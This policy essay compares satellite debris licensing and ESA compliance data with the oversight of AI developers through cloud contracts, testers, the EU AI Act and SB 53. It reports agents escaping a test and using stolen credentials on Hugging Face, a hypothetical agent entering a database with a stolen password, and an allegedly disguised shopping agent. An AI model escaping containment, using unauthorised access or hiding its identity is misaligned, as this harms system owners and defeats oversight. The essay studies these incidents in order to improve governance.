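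The European Parliament's committee wants any decision to accept another country's rules as equivalent to expire after four years, with one possible extension of a year. This would make it harder for a country to pass a strict law, win access for its companies and then stop enforcing the law. Conditions on market access don't put pressure on an operator that sells nothing abroad, such as a national military or a company that serves only its home market.

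### Separating the effect of licences from that of the guidelines

No published study appears to have measured how much licences have improved disposal beyond what voluntary guidelines alone would have achieved. Some national rules predate the UN guidelines. The FCC adopted debris rules for satellites in 2004, three years before the UN guidelines, and the British act allowed disposal conditions in 1986. The UN text may have strengthened the practice in those countries, but it cannot have started it. It could have mattered more for France and Japan, whose laws came later, and for the smaller states that borrowed its wording.

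A fair test would compare how operators' behaviour changed after their country passed a debris law with how it changed over the same period in countries without one. If the share of satellites disposed of on time rose from 50 to 80% in the first group and from 50 to 70% in the second, guidelines, better engineering and commercial caution would account for 20 of the 30 percentage points, and licences for at most 10. The effect of licences might be smaller, because governments that pass debris laws tend to be those whose companies and space agencies already took the problem seriously.

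SpaceX complicates any such comparison. It holds American licences and owns most of the world's working satellites. It had its own reasons to fly them in low orbits, so an average over all satellites would credit the FCC with decisions that SpaceX might have made anyway. A researcher should therefore count operators as well as satellites, and exclude satellites that comply only because atmospheric drag brings them down.

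The 5-year rule is a cleaner test because it is one of the few points on which a national licence is much stricter than the IADC guidelines, which allow 25 years. If American companies begin to fit engines or choose orbits that just meet the 5-year limit, while operators under a 25-year limit carry on as before, the licence is the most likely cause. American government satellites are a useful comparison group because they have the same suppliers but kept the longer limit.

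Researchers can look for changes in satellite design now, but they will have to wait longer to see whether operators dispose of their satellites. A satellite launched in October 2024 on a five-year mission will stop working in October 2029, and its operator will then have until October 2034 to bring it down.

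## Finding who could set conditions of access for AI developers

A satellite company obeys its government's debris rules largely because it can't operate without a licence. In the US and Europe, an AI developer needs no such permission to train a model or deploy an agent. But it needs computers, credible test results and access to other people's websites and software, and anyone who can refuse one of these could set conditions for providing it.

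### Cloud providers and public computing programmes

The standard terms of the large cloud companies already forbid some of the conduct a shared norm would cover. Amazon Web Services bans customers from using its machines to violate the security or availability of anyone else's computers. It can suspend an account immediately if it decides the customer's activity threatens Amazon's systems or a third party. Google and Microsoft have similar terms. These standard terms don't specify how customers must contain an AI agent, and they set no fixed deadline for reporting an escape. The largest AI developers also negotiate their own contracts, which outsiders can't read.

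Providers sometimes use their power to suspend service. In January 2021 Amazon cut off Parler, a social network, for failing to remove violent posts, and a federal judge refused to order it to restore the service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft said it had checked the report against its own business records and had not read the customer's data. The case shows that a provider can act against a powerful customer but may learn about a breach from a newspaper.

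No large provider appears to have publicly suspended a leading AI developer over the conduct of its agents. Providers have commercial reasons to be lenient. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same in OpenAI, so each would damage its own investment by suspending the developer it backs. The big developers also rent from several providers and could move some of their work elsewhere. But a provider could also be too strict. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build models themselves, and could use a safety condition to hold back a competitor.

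Public computing programmes have less of a conflict of interest. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, gives time on them to researchers and companies in those countries. Applicants describe their project, experts or staff assess it, and users report on the results. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives American researchers and teachers access to computing from government agencies and companies. Users must also follow the rules of whichever organisation supplies the machines. Either programme can refuse an application or end a project's access, but neither appears to have publicly suspended a user for unsafe AI work.

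They are weak gatekeepers mainly because the leading developers don't need them. EuroHPC's fast-track scheme for companies offers up to 50,000 hours on a graphics processor, the type of chip that trains most AI models. Meta used about 30.8 million such hours, more than 600 times as many, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. EuroHPC has a separate scheme for larger projects, but a company that trains models on Meta's scale will normally rent or buy its own machines.

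### Developers that own their machines

Google, Meta and xAI run many of their models in their own data centres. A rule in a cloud contract can't cover that work, because the company isn't renting the machines from a provider that could set conditions. Much stricter cloud terms would also give other developers a reason to build their own data centres, though only rich companies could afford to.

Such a company still has to buy chips, most often from Nvidia. A chip maker could refuse to sell to a customer with a bad record, but chips already installed in a data centre would keep working. Governments have more control over sales. The US requires licences to export its most advanced AI chips to certain countries, including China, so officials can attach conditions to a shipment. These rules exist mainly to protect national security, and they don't apply to data centres within the US.

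Local permits could also carry conditions for AI developers. xAI, for example, needed an air-quality permit from the county health department for gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. The main American control on satellite debris grew out of radio licensing, so there is a precedent for attaching rules to a permit issued for another purpose. A health department can limit a turbine's emissions, but a court would probably strike down a condition about how the company tests its agents unless a legislature had authorised it.

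### Testers who need the developer's permission

Anyone can download a public test, such as those in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect collection, so its publisher cannot deny a developer access. Testers can refuse to run a private test for a developer that has leaked questions before, but this gives the developer a reason to keep questions secret only if it wants the result.

Testers of an unreleased model depend on the developer more than the developer depends on them. The UK institute is part of the government but has no legal power to demand a model, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements. These agreements typically cover what the testers may see, how they protect it and what they may publish, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline.

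Independent testers are in a weaker position. METR is an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, including how long a task they can finish on their own. It has avoided taking payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access to their models. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to review and approve the text before publication. Readers can't know what METR would have written without that condition, though the report was still useful and METR was right to disclose it.

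Developers control access for researchers who test their models without such an agreement. Testing whether a model will help with a crime may break the developer's terms of use, and the developer can close the researcher's account. In March 2024 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety testing from account suspensions and lawsuits.

Testers would gain power if somebody else refused to deal with an untested model. An insurer could ask for an independent report before covering a developer, or a government could do so before buying its products. The White House agreement of September 2026 is a step in this direction because it calls for outside evaluators, but it is only a page long. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating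 ambition*. Such an agreement obliges a company to have an evaluator but doesn't give the evaluator a right to see any particular record.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned the people who pass information to outside testers. In July the company had revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

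On 9 October OpenAI said that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out, but did not explain what information was involved. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the underlying disagreement as being about how employees may work with outside evaluators.

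The researchers gave a different account in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak said the company's stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside.

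The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to limit what its staff send to an evaluator, since the material might include customers' data or details that would help an attacker. Korbak could have broken a particular rule while generally doing his job. But OpenAI chose the evaluator, employed the people who briefed it and decided which disclosures were improper. Under that arrangement, an employee who is unsure whether METR may see a document has a strong personal reason to hold it back.

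A better agreement would list the records that the evaluator may see and name someone outside the company to settle disputes about the rest. It would also let the evaluator say publicly that the company had refused a request. OpenAI could still punish a real leak, but employees would know beforehand what counted as one.

A month after the dismissals, OpenAI signed the Paris declaration. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands recognises the importance of "transparent reporting lines that protect internal researchers". Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Neither passage clearly protects an employee who gives information to a private evaluator. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a similar gap. It protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable colleagues, but METR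 does not fall into any of these categories.

### Code hosts, package registries and websites

The organisations that run the deployment environment have practical ways to stop an agent, and they use them often. GitHub requires a person to set up any automated account, accept the terms for it and take responsibility for what it does. It can suspend an account that spreads malware or floods the site with requests, and project maintainers can block a contributor or limit who may propose changes.

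Package registries distribute ready-made software that programmers build into their own programs. They can stop new downloads of a malicious package by removing it, but they can't delete copies already installed. In September 2025 GitHub, which owns the npm registry, removed more than 500 packages that a self-spreading program had infected. In March 2024 PyPI, the main registry for the Python language, stopped accepting new users and projects for about ten hours during a wave of malicious uploads. This also held up legitimate programmers, because PyPI couldn't identify the attackers quickly enough to block only them.

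Marketplaces for agents and their add-ons resemble app stores. The operator can inspect a product before listing it and remove it if it proves harmful. This is closer to a space licence than anything else in the deployment environment, because approval comes before use. But a developer can usually offer an agent from its own website instead.

Websites have long relied on a voluntary norm in which the owner posts a file called robots.txt, listing the pages that automated programs should not visit. The file does not block programs that ignore it. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking known AI data-collecting programs by default for new customers. One company's default setting can therefore restrict access to a large part of the web.

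Blocking works only when the website can recognise the agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary web browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. If agents don't have to identify themselves, a developer banned from a website can keep sending its agents there under another name.

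Some agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, now digitally sign their requests so that a website can check where a visit comes from. This serves the same purpose as the FCC's requirement that satellites be trackable. A website could admit signed agents freely and limit the rest. That would make signatures valuable to developers, and the body that issued or recognised them could then withdraw recognition from a developer that repeatedly caused harm. Some of the burden would fall on small developers and on people with good reasons to browse anonymously, whom a cautious website might also shut out.

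### What European and Californian law requires

Unlike private gatekeepers, statutes can reach every developer that does business in a jurisdiction, including those with their own machines. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are the two most relevant. Both rely on texts that began as voluntary promises or industry practice, but neither requires a licence before a developer trains a model.

| | American satellite licence | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
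|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed first? | Yes | No | No |
| Source of the detailed rules | FCC regulations and the operator's own plan | A code written by independent experts, or another method that meets the act | The developer's own published framework |
| Incident reports | Regular reports twice a year | Within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
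| Strongest sanction | Loss of the licence | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

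The code of practice turns these general duties into procedures. For example, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days. It must also arrange independent outside evaluation, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. This is much more exact than the equivalent promise in Paris, though developers could too easily use the second exception while there are few evaluators.

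Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta remains subject to the act, but must show by other means that it complies. The code therefore works rather like an industry standard under a national space law that lets operators choose their method. It gives developers a convenient way to satisfy a binding duty, but its wording doesn't bind every developer.

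California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company uses national and international standards and accepted industry practice. Many companies first promised such documents at the 2024 Seoul summit. That promise had no legal force, but developers covered by SB 53 can now be penalized for failing to publish or follow a framework.

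The result resembles the FCC's case against Dish, which paid a fine for departing from its own disposal plan. It also shares that case's weakness, since a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company with $50 billion in revenue, which the EU could fine up to $1.5 billion.

Neither law fits accidents on shared infrastructure well. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent that steals a password and reads a stranger's files may not qualify. The AI Act covers more kinds of harm, but it applies to models on the European market and excludes those still used only for research or development, so it may not cover an unreleased model that escapes during testing. SB 53 does better here because it requires large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from their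 internal use of models.

Prior approval is possible for AI. Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. This gives Chinese officials a power similar to that of a space licensing authority. But the rules largely concern political content, and they apply to services for the public rather than to tests inside a company.

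### Data centres in orbit

An AI data centre in orbit is also a satellite, so an American company that owns one needs a licence and has to follow debris rules. On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved part of SpaceX's application for Starmind, a network of up to one million computing satellites. SpaceX also plans to fly 42,000 Starlink internet satellites, as Smith notes in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX is the first to get approval, but nine companies have plans for data centres in orbit, five of them American.

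SpaceX has approval for the network but still has to build it. It has until November 2033 to get one satellite working in its assigned orbit. It must then have 100,000 in operation by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full number by 2040. The FCC sets such deadlines to stop companies from holding radio frequencies they don't use.

SpaceX's permission to launch depends on altitude. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the FCC's order lists six altitude bands and accepts the company's debris plan for the two below 600 km. The other four begin at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and have its licence modified before using them. The FCC postponed a decision on whether SpaceX may send some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead of bringing them down within five years. In its application, SpaceX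 promised a "robust and redundant propulsion system" with enough fuel for disposal, which is hard to check before the satellites fly.

Opponents had wanted a stricter review. Amazon's Kuiper satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society raised concerns about debris and collisions, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The Secure World Foundation, which works to keep space usable, asked the FCC to refuse or postpone all of SpaceX's exemption requests until it had enough detail to judge the risk of the whole network.

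The foundation's request matters because the FCC applies its usual collision limit of 1 in 1,000 to each satellite separately. If a million satellites each had a risk just below that, the expected number of collisions with large objects could be nearly 1,000. The true figure should be far lower, because operators may count the risk as zero while a satellite can steer. The main worry is then breakdowns, because if 1% of the satellites failed in orbit, 10,000 would be drifting out of control, more than half the number of all satellites working in November 2026.

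The FCC will be able to follow some of this through SpaceX's twice-yearly reports on re-entries and close approaches. No AI developer has to publish comparable figures on how its agents behave.

The FCC has limited authority over Starmind because it regulates radio but not lasers. The satellites will communicate mainly by laser through the Starlink network, and the new licence covers radio frequencies for backup and emergency control. A company that could do without its own radio link might therefore not need an FCC licence for its computing satellites, although it would run a serious risk of losing control of them. The US would still have to authorise and supervise the satellites under the Outer Space Treaty, but it would need another agency to do so.

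The licence also covers only the satellite, not the model running on it. The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, and it would have even less reason to claim authority over an AI agent. An agent running in orbit could break into a hospital's computers while SpaceX met every condition of its debris plan.

### An incident rule in a computing contract

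Cloud contracts could fill part of this gap without a new law. The following clause uses the same kind of event as the incident rule proposed for the Paris signatories, but a provider could enforce it by limiting access to its machines:

> If a model that the customer runs on the provider's machines gains access to a computer, account or data without the owner's permission, the customer will notify the provider and the owner within 24 hours of its staff or software first recording the event. The provider will keep records of outgoing connections for twelve months. Each month, a reviewer named in this contract will compare the customer's notices with those records, the customer's monitoring logs and complaints from outsiders. If the reviewer finds a late or missing notice, the provider will block outgoing connections from the customer's training and testing machines for seven days. After a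 second such finding within a year, the provider will suspend those machines for thirty days. The customer may appeal to an independent arbitrator.

Suppose the customer's monitoring software records at 9 a.m. on Monday that an agent has used a stolen password to enter a stranger's database. The customer has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to send a notice. Nobody reads the alert until Thursday, when an engineer informs the provider and the owner of the database. At the end of the month, the reviewer sees the time of the alert and finds that the notice was two days late. The provider then blocks the connections for a week, during which the customer can continue any work that doesn't need the internet.

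The deadline is only 24 hours because the owner may still be able to change the password before the agent or somebody else uses it again. The notice needs only the basic facts at that stage. A prompt notice carries no penalty under the clause. The sanction does not apply to the machines that serve the customer's own users, since switching those off could harm a school or hospital that had done nothing wrong.

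Whether the sanction is large enough to make a developer report an escape depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose reporting would cost the developer $2 million in legal fees and lost business, and a seven-day block would cost it $4 million in delayed work. If the reviewer would discover a hidden escape 60% of the time, silence has an expected cost of $2.4 million, so the developer does better to report. At 40%, the expected cost falls to $1.6 million, and the developer will stay quiet unless it already has one breach on its record. With a prior breach, it risks the longer suspension, which might cost $20 million, and the expected cost of silence rises to $8 million.

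The provider's records often can't show what an agent did on an outside system, so the reviewer would have to rely on the customer's logs, which the customer might not keep honestly. Victims' complaints are a useful check on both, but some victims never notice the harm.

A provider might also decide not to enforce the clause against a customer that pays it hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Having a reviewer make the finding and fixing the penalty in advance both help, but the provider and customer could still agree to ignore the result. The contract could therefore let the owner of the damaged system enforce the clause. English law, for example, allows a contract to give this right to someone who never signed it.

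Competition between providers is harder to deal with. Ideally, the large providers would adopt the clause together, but competition authorities may object if rivals agree on when to refuse a customer. Providers could reduce that risk by letting an independent standards body write the clause and each deciding separately whether to use it. Governments could also require the clause from any cloud company that wants a government contract.

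EuroHPC and the National AI Research Resource could try the clause first. They lose no revenue when they suspend a user, and a project that depends on free computing can't easily go elsewhere. Most of their users aren't the developers whose agents pose the greatest risk, but a year of notices would show how many are trivial and whether a reviewer can tell when one is missing.

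## Measuring who complies

ESA uses tracking data to estimate whether operators removed their dead satellites in time, while outsiders mostly judge AI developers by what the developers publish. Even for satellites, a high compliance rate can be misleading. According to ESA's latest figures, about 92% of medium-sized satellites meet the 25-year limit, but nearly all of them flew so low that they would have met it without any effort.

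### How ESA judges a satellite without asking its owner

ESA prefers tracking data to a survey of owners because it could not identify every owner and some might not answer. Its analysts take most orbits from catalogues maintained by the US military and two Russian organisations, and look up each object's size and mass in ESA's own database. They also add rocket stages that came down before anyone could catalogue them, because leaving these out would hide some of the most successful disposals.

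ESA first estimates when each satellite's mission ended. A working satellite with an engine corrects its orbit from time to time, so when the corrections stop for at least a calendar year, ESA treats the mission as over. Because of that wait, the May 2026 report covers satellites in low Earth orbit only to the end of 2024, but rocket stages to the end of 2025. A satellite without an engine makes no corrections, so ESA assigns it a typical mission length based on satellites of the same kind, such as scientific or military ones, that do have engines.

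ESA then predicts how long the object will take to fall. It measures how strongly air drag slows the object by fitting a path to its positions over a long period without manoeuvres, then calculates the orbit forward until re-entry. The result depends heavily on solar activity, so for objects likely to stay up for 5 to 50 years, ESA repeats the calculation with starting dates spread across the 11-year solar cycle. It normally uses the median result, but uses a more cautious one for very elongated orbits.

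A hypothetical satellite at 700 km makes its last correction in March 2022. After a full year without another, ESA records its mission as having ended in 2022. Eleven estimates of its remaining time in orbit range from 22 to 31 years, with a median of 26, so it fails the 25-year limit. It would have passed with a median of 24. ESA warns that such estimates can change between editions of its report, and it finalizes an object's classification only after 25 years.

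Finally, ESA sorts the objects by their operators' behaviour, based on whether the working orbit already met the limit, whether the operator tried to dispose of the object, and whether the final orbit meets the limit. This gives six classes. Controlled re-entries, in which the operator steers the object into the atmosphere at a chosen time and place, are a seventh.

ESA deliberately leaves out who owns each object, so its report gives the share of satellites that comply without naming the companies that don't. This weakens the pressure on any one company. But the orbits are public, so an insurer or customer could hire an analyst to repeat the calculation for a particular operator.

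### What tracking can't reveal

ESA publishes no compliance rate for passivation, because venting fuel is hard to tell from an ordinary manoeuvre. It counts a disposal as successful if the satellite will leave the protected region in time, even if the satellite still has fuel on board and could explode on the way down. Collision avoidance is also hard to identify from tracking data, since a satellite dodging debris can look like one making a routine correction.

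Explosions provide some evidence about passivation, but it arrives late. Over the past twenty years, an average of 9.8 objects a year have broken up unintentionally. Propulsion systems caused 43% of all break-ups in the last ten years, and electrical faults caused another 8%. Half of the break-ups in the twenty-year period happened more than five years after launch, when the engineers who designed the craft may have moved on. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the number of explosions, because some of these objects were still working when they broke up and many craft with fuel on board never explode.

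ESA uses documents instead to check whether its own missions comply. *Status of ESA Missions Compliance and Evolution of Requirements* (Letizia, de Courson and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers from outside each project review its debris plans as the design develops. Only ESA's Director General can approve an exception. Designers must show at least a 90% chance that passivation will succeed, or 95% for geostationary satellites and for those in low orbits that would take more than 25 years to decay.

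By January 2026, these reviews had found that 57% of the missions ESA contributes to were closely aligned with its "Zero Debris" principles, which are stricter than the international guidelines. They also found that alignment on passivation tended to worsen as projects moved from one review to the next. The reviewers found this problem, which tracking data could not have revealed, because ESA can demand the files of any project it helps to pay for. It does not have that power over a private operator elsewhere.

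### ESA's figures for 2026

Most compliance rates in ESA's summary are ranges, which appear to run from the worst year of the past decade to the best. The ranges are not margins of error, and ESA describes all its compliance figures as estimates.

- Of the satellites under 1,000 kg that ended missions in low Earth orbit since 2020, between 86 and 99%, depending on their mass, flew where drag alone would bring them down within 25 years.
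- Of the satellites above 1,000 kg, only 57% will leave within 25 years.
- Of the total mass of rocket stages that reached the end of their work in low Earth orbit over the decade, between 60 and 90% complied. Controlled re-entries rose from 10% to more than 65%.
- In geostationary orbit, operators tried to dispose of between 85 and 100% of their satellites and succeeded with between 70 and 90%. The trend is upward, but 2015 and 2022 were notably bad years.

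The heaviest satellites have the lowest compliance rate and do the most damage when they break up. Counting satellites obscures this because a five-tonne satellite counts the same as a five-kilogram one. When ESA measures compliance by mass instead, the rate over the decade is between 40 and 90%, again with a rising trend.

### Counting only the satellites that had to act

ESA's chart for satellites between 100 and 1,000 kg gives a share for each of its seven classes. Its caption describes a breakdown by decade, while the summary refers to missions that have ended since 2020. The two descriptions agree for the latest chart, which covers five years because the data stop at the end of 2024.

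| What happened to the satellite | Share under the 25-year limit | Share under the 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| The operator carried out a controlled re-entry | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Its working orbit met the limit, and the operator did nothing | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| Its working orbit met the limit, and the operator disposed of it anyway | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Its working orbit was too high, and the operator lowered it enough | 0.7% | 2.6% |
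| Its working orbit met the limit, but a later change left it too high | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Its working orbit was too high, and the operator tried to lower it but failed | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Its working orbit was too high, and the operator did nothing | 7.1% | 10.6% |

Under the 25-year limit, the compliant share is

0.3 + 40.0 + 51.0 + 0.7 = 92.0%

But 40.0 + 51.0 = 91.0% were in orbits that met the limit naturally. Leaving out the controlled re-entries, the satellites that complied only if the operator acted make up

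0.7 + 0.9 + 7.1 = 8.7%

Operators succeeded with 0.7 of those 8.7 points, or about 8%, and made no attempt with 7.1. Counting the controlled re-entries as satellites that required action would raise the success rate only to 11%.

ESA reports in its summary that up to 85% of satellites in non-compliant orbits were successfully disposed of, far more than 8%. The figure is higher because the chart behind it counts satellites that were already low enough to meet the limit as successes if their operators brought them down faster. It excludes such satellites only if their operators did nothing. Applying that method to the 100 to 1,000 kg class gives 52.0 successes out of 60.1, or 87%.

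Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 87% is how often operators who needed to act, or chose to, ended up with a compliant satellite. The 8% is how often they complied when the guideline required them to act, which makes it the better test of a voluntary rule. Still, operators did some good by bringing the 51.0% down early, since a satellite that leaves orbit within months cannot collide with anything in the years it would otherwise have spent there.

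The limit also affects the success rate. Under the 5-year limit, operators had to act on 14.7% of the same satellites and succeeded with 2.6% of the total, or 18% of those that needed action. Operators' behavior had not changed, but the stricter limit moved some satellites, including some that operators had lowered successfully, into the group that needed action.

The calculation gives similarly low success rates for other sizes of satellite under the 25-year limit.

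| Mass | Complied | Working orbit already met the limit | Had to act | Success among those that had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 99% | 0.9% | None |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 87% | 12.7% | 3% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 91% | 8.7% | 8% |
| Above 1,000 kg | 57% | 41% | 49% | 12% |

The table again leaves controlled re-entries out of the last two columns. This omission matters most for the heaviest satellites, where controlled re-entries made up 9% of the total. If all the satellites that made controlled re-entries had to act, the success rate in that class would be about 26%.

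These rates are based on few satellites. ESA gives only percentages for each class, but if 1,500 satellites of 100 to 1,000 kg had retired, the 0.7% would be ten or eleven of them. One operator retiring a fleet could change the result completely, and that has probably happened. The chart labelled 2010 gives a success rate of about 24%. Despite its caption, it probably counts every mission that has ended since 2010, because the similar chart labelled 1990 contains far more early disposals than operators are likely to have made in the 1990s. ESA notes that a communications constellation left low Earth orbit in 2018 and 2019. The dates match the retirement of Iridium's first satellites, which flew at about 780 km, too high to comply without manoeuvring.

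As a check on the 8% figure, ESA assumes in its long-term simulations that 15% of satellites outside constellations are disposed of successfully, based on missions that ended from 2017 onwards. For rocket stages, it assumes 70%. The 15% covers all sizes of satellite and a longer period than the 8%, so the two should not match exactly. Both satellite figures are far below the common target of 90%.

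### Why the figures improved

The overall compliance rate can rise without any operator taking more care. Suppose 100 satellites retire each year. Sixty are in orbits low enough that they comply without any action, and the owners of the other 40 lower four, so 64% comply. A new constellation then adds 900 retirements a year, all from similarly low orbits. Compliance rises to 96%, but the old operators still have 36 satellites a year that don't comply.

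The use of low orbits appears to explain much of the recent improvement in compliance. ESA finds that almost 90% of constellation satellites comply naturally with the 25-year limit because their operators chose low orbits. An article on ESA's 2023 report by Kratos, a space and defence company, noted that Starlink satellites flew low enough to comply with no effort, while OneWeb's, at 1,200 km, needed special measures. Measured by satellite mass, the highest compliance rate for any year in that report was 70%. Three years later the highest rate had reached 90%, although neither the UN guidelines nor the 25-year limit had changed.

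Operators have commercial reasons to choose low orbits regardless of the guidelines. Signals reach the ground sooner, cameras capture finer detail, and shared launches carry many small satellites to similar low altitudes at a low price. A university that buys the cheapest place on a rocket may comply without having read the guidelines.

Natural compliance is sometimes deliberate, though. SpaceX first planned to fly its early Starlink satellites at about 1,150 km. In 2018 it asked the FCC for permission to use 550 km instead, citing less debris as one reason. The guidelines and the licensing process may therefore have influenced the choice of orbit, but ESA's classes would not reflect that influence. An operator that chooses a low orbit does more for everyone's safety than one that flies high and relies on its engine working years later.

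The 25-year limit doesn't easily explain why 51.0% of the satellites left early, because their operators would have met it by doing nothing. A better explanation is that an operator with a large fleet has an interest in protecting it. Operators may also have been keeping promises made in their licence applications, and ESA's data can't separate the two motives.

The evidence that licences in general improve compliance is weaker. The 2023 article reported that commercial operators cleared their satellites from orbit more often than military operators did. Licensing could explain this difference, since armed forces generally don't need licences, but so could the fact that most large constellations are commercial. The FCC's 5-year limit cannot explain any of the improvement in satellite disposal, because it took effect for new launches only three months before ESA's satellite data end.

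The best evidence for the guidelines comes from geostationary orbit, where satellites comply only if their operators act, and each disposal costs the operator weeks of income. A success rate of 70 to 90% is therefore an achievement for a rule that began as voluntary. Operators also had other reasons to comply, because their satellites share one narrow ring and many operators hold licences that require disposal. But the agreed formula gave them a common standard to meet.

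Rocket stages are an intermediate case. A controlled re-entry takes a working engine and spare fuel, so the rise in controlled re-entries from 10% to more than 65% reflects deliberate action. ESA links part of the rise to launches of large constellations, whose owners have their own satellites to protect.

### Scoring what AI companies publish

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made the Biden White House eight promises about AI, such as to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how much evidence of compliance the companies had published. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own words, and searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

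Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in their published abstract and 53% in another version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may comply without publishing proof, and that only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. This ambiguity matters most for model weights, because describing their defences in detail may help a thief. A careful company and a careless one could therefore both score zero. Some of the companies also develop few models themselves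 and have little to protect.

The scores can also be too high, because a company can publish an impressive security policy and never train anyone to follow it. Satellite disposal avoids this problem because ESA measures where the satellite went rather than relying on what the operator promised. The closest orbital equivalent to securing model weights is passivation, which is also hidden from outside observers. ESA publishes no compliance rate for passivation, whereas Wang and colleagues scored missing evidence as zero. Their approach gives companies a reason to disclose more, but it makes the average score unsuitable for estimating how many promises companies kept.

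There is also no earlier measurement of the companies' conduct for comparison, so a company that already ran a bug bounty scheme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, got credit for continuing it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report, within about six months of making a promise, what they did to keep it and how that differs from what they would have done anyway. The orbital data have the same problem, since a satellite that was always going to fly at 500 km counts as compliant.

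### Audits of the Seoul commitments

The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 16 original signatories, four that joined later and 12 published policies. Eight of the 20 companies, or 40%, therefore did not keep this promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same total and finds that none of the three Chinese companies on its list had published a framework.

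*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) names only six companies that failed to publish a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul but appear in neither of the paper's lists.

The paper, revised in March 2026, is by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored the contents of the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing answer to each criterion.

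The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and young companies were never likely to meet it. More seriously, most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has broken its promise. Several companies also measure their risks against those of competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others may follow without breaking their own rules.

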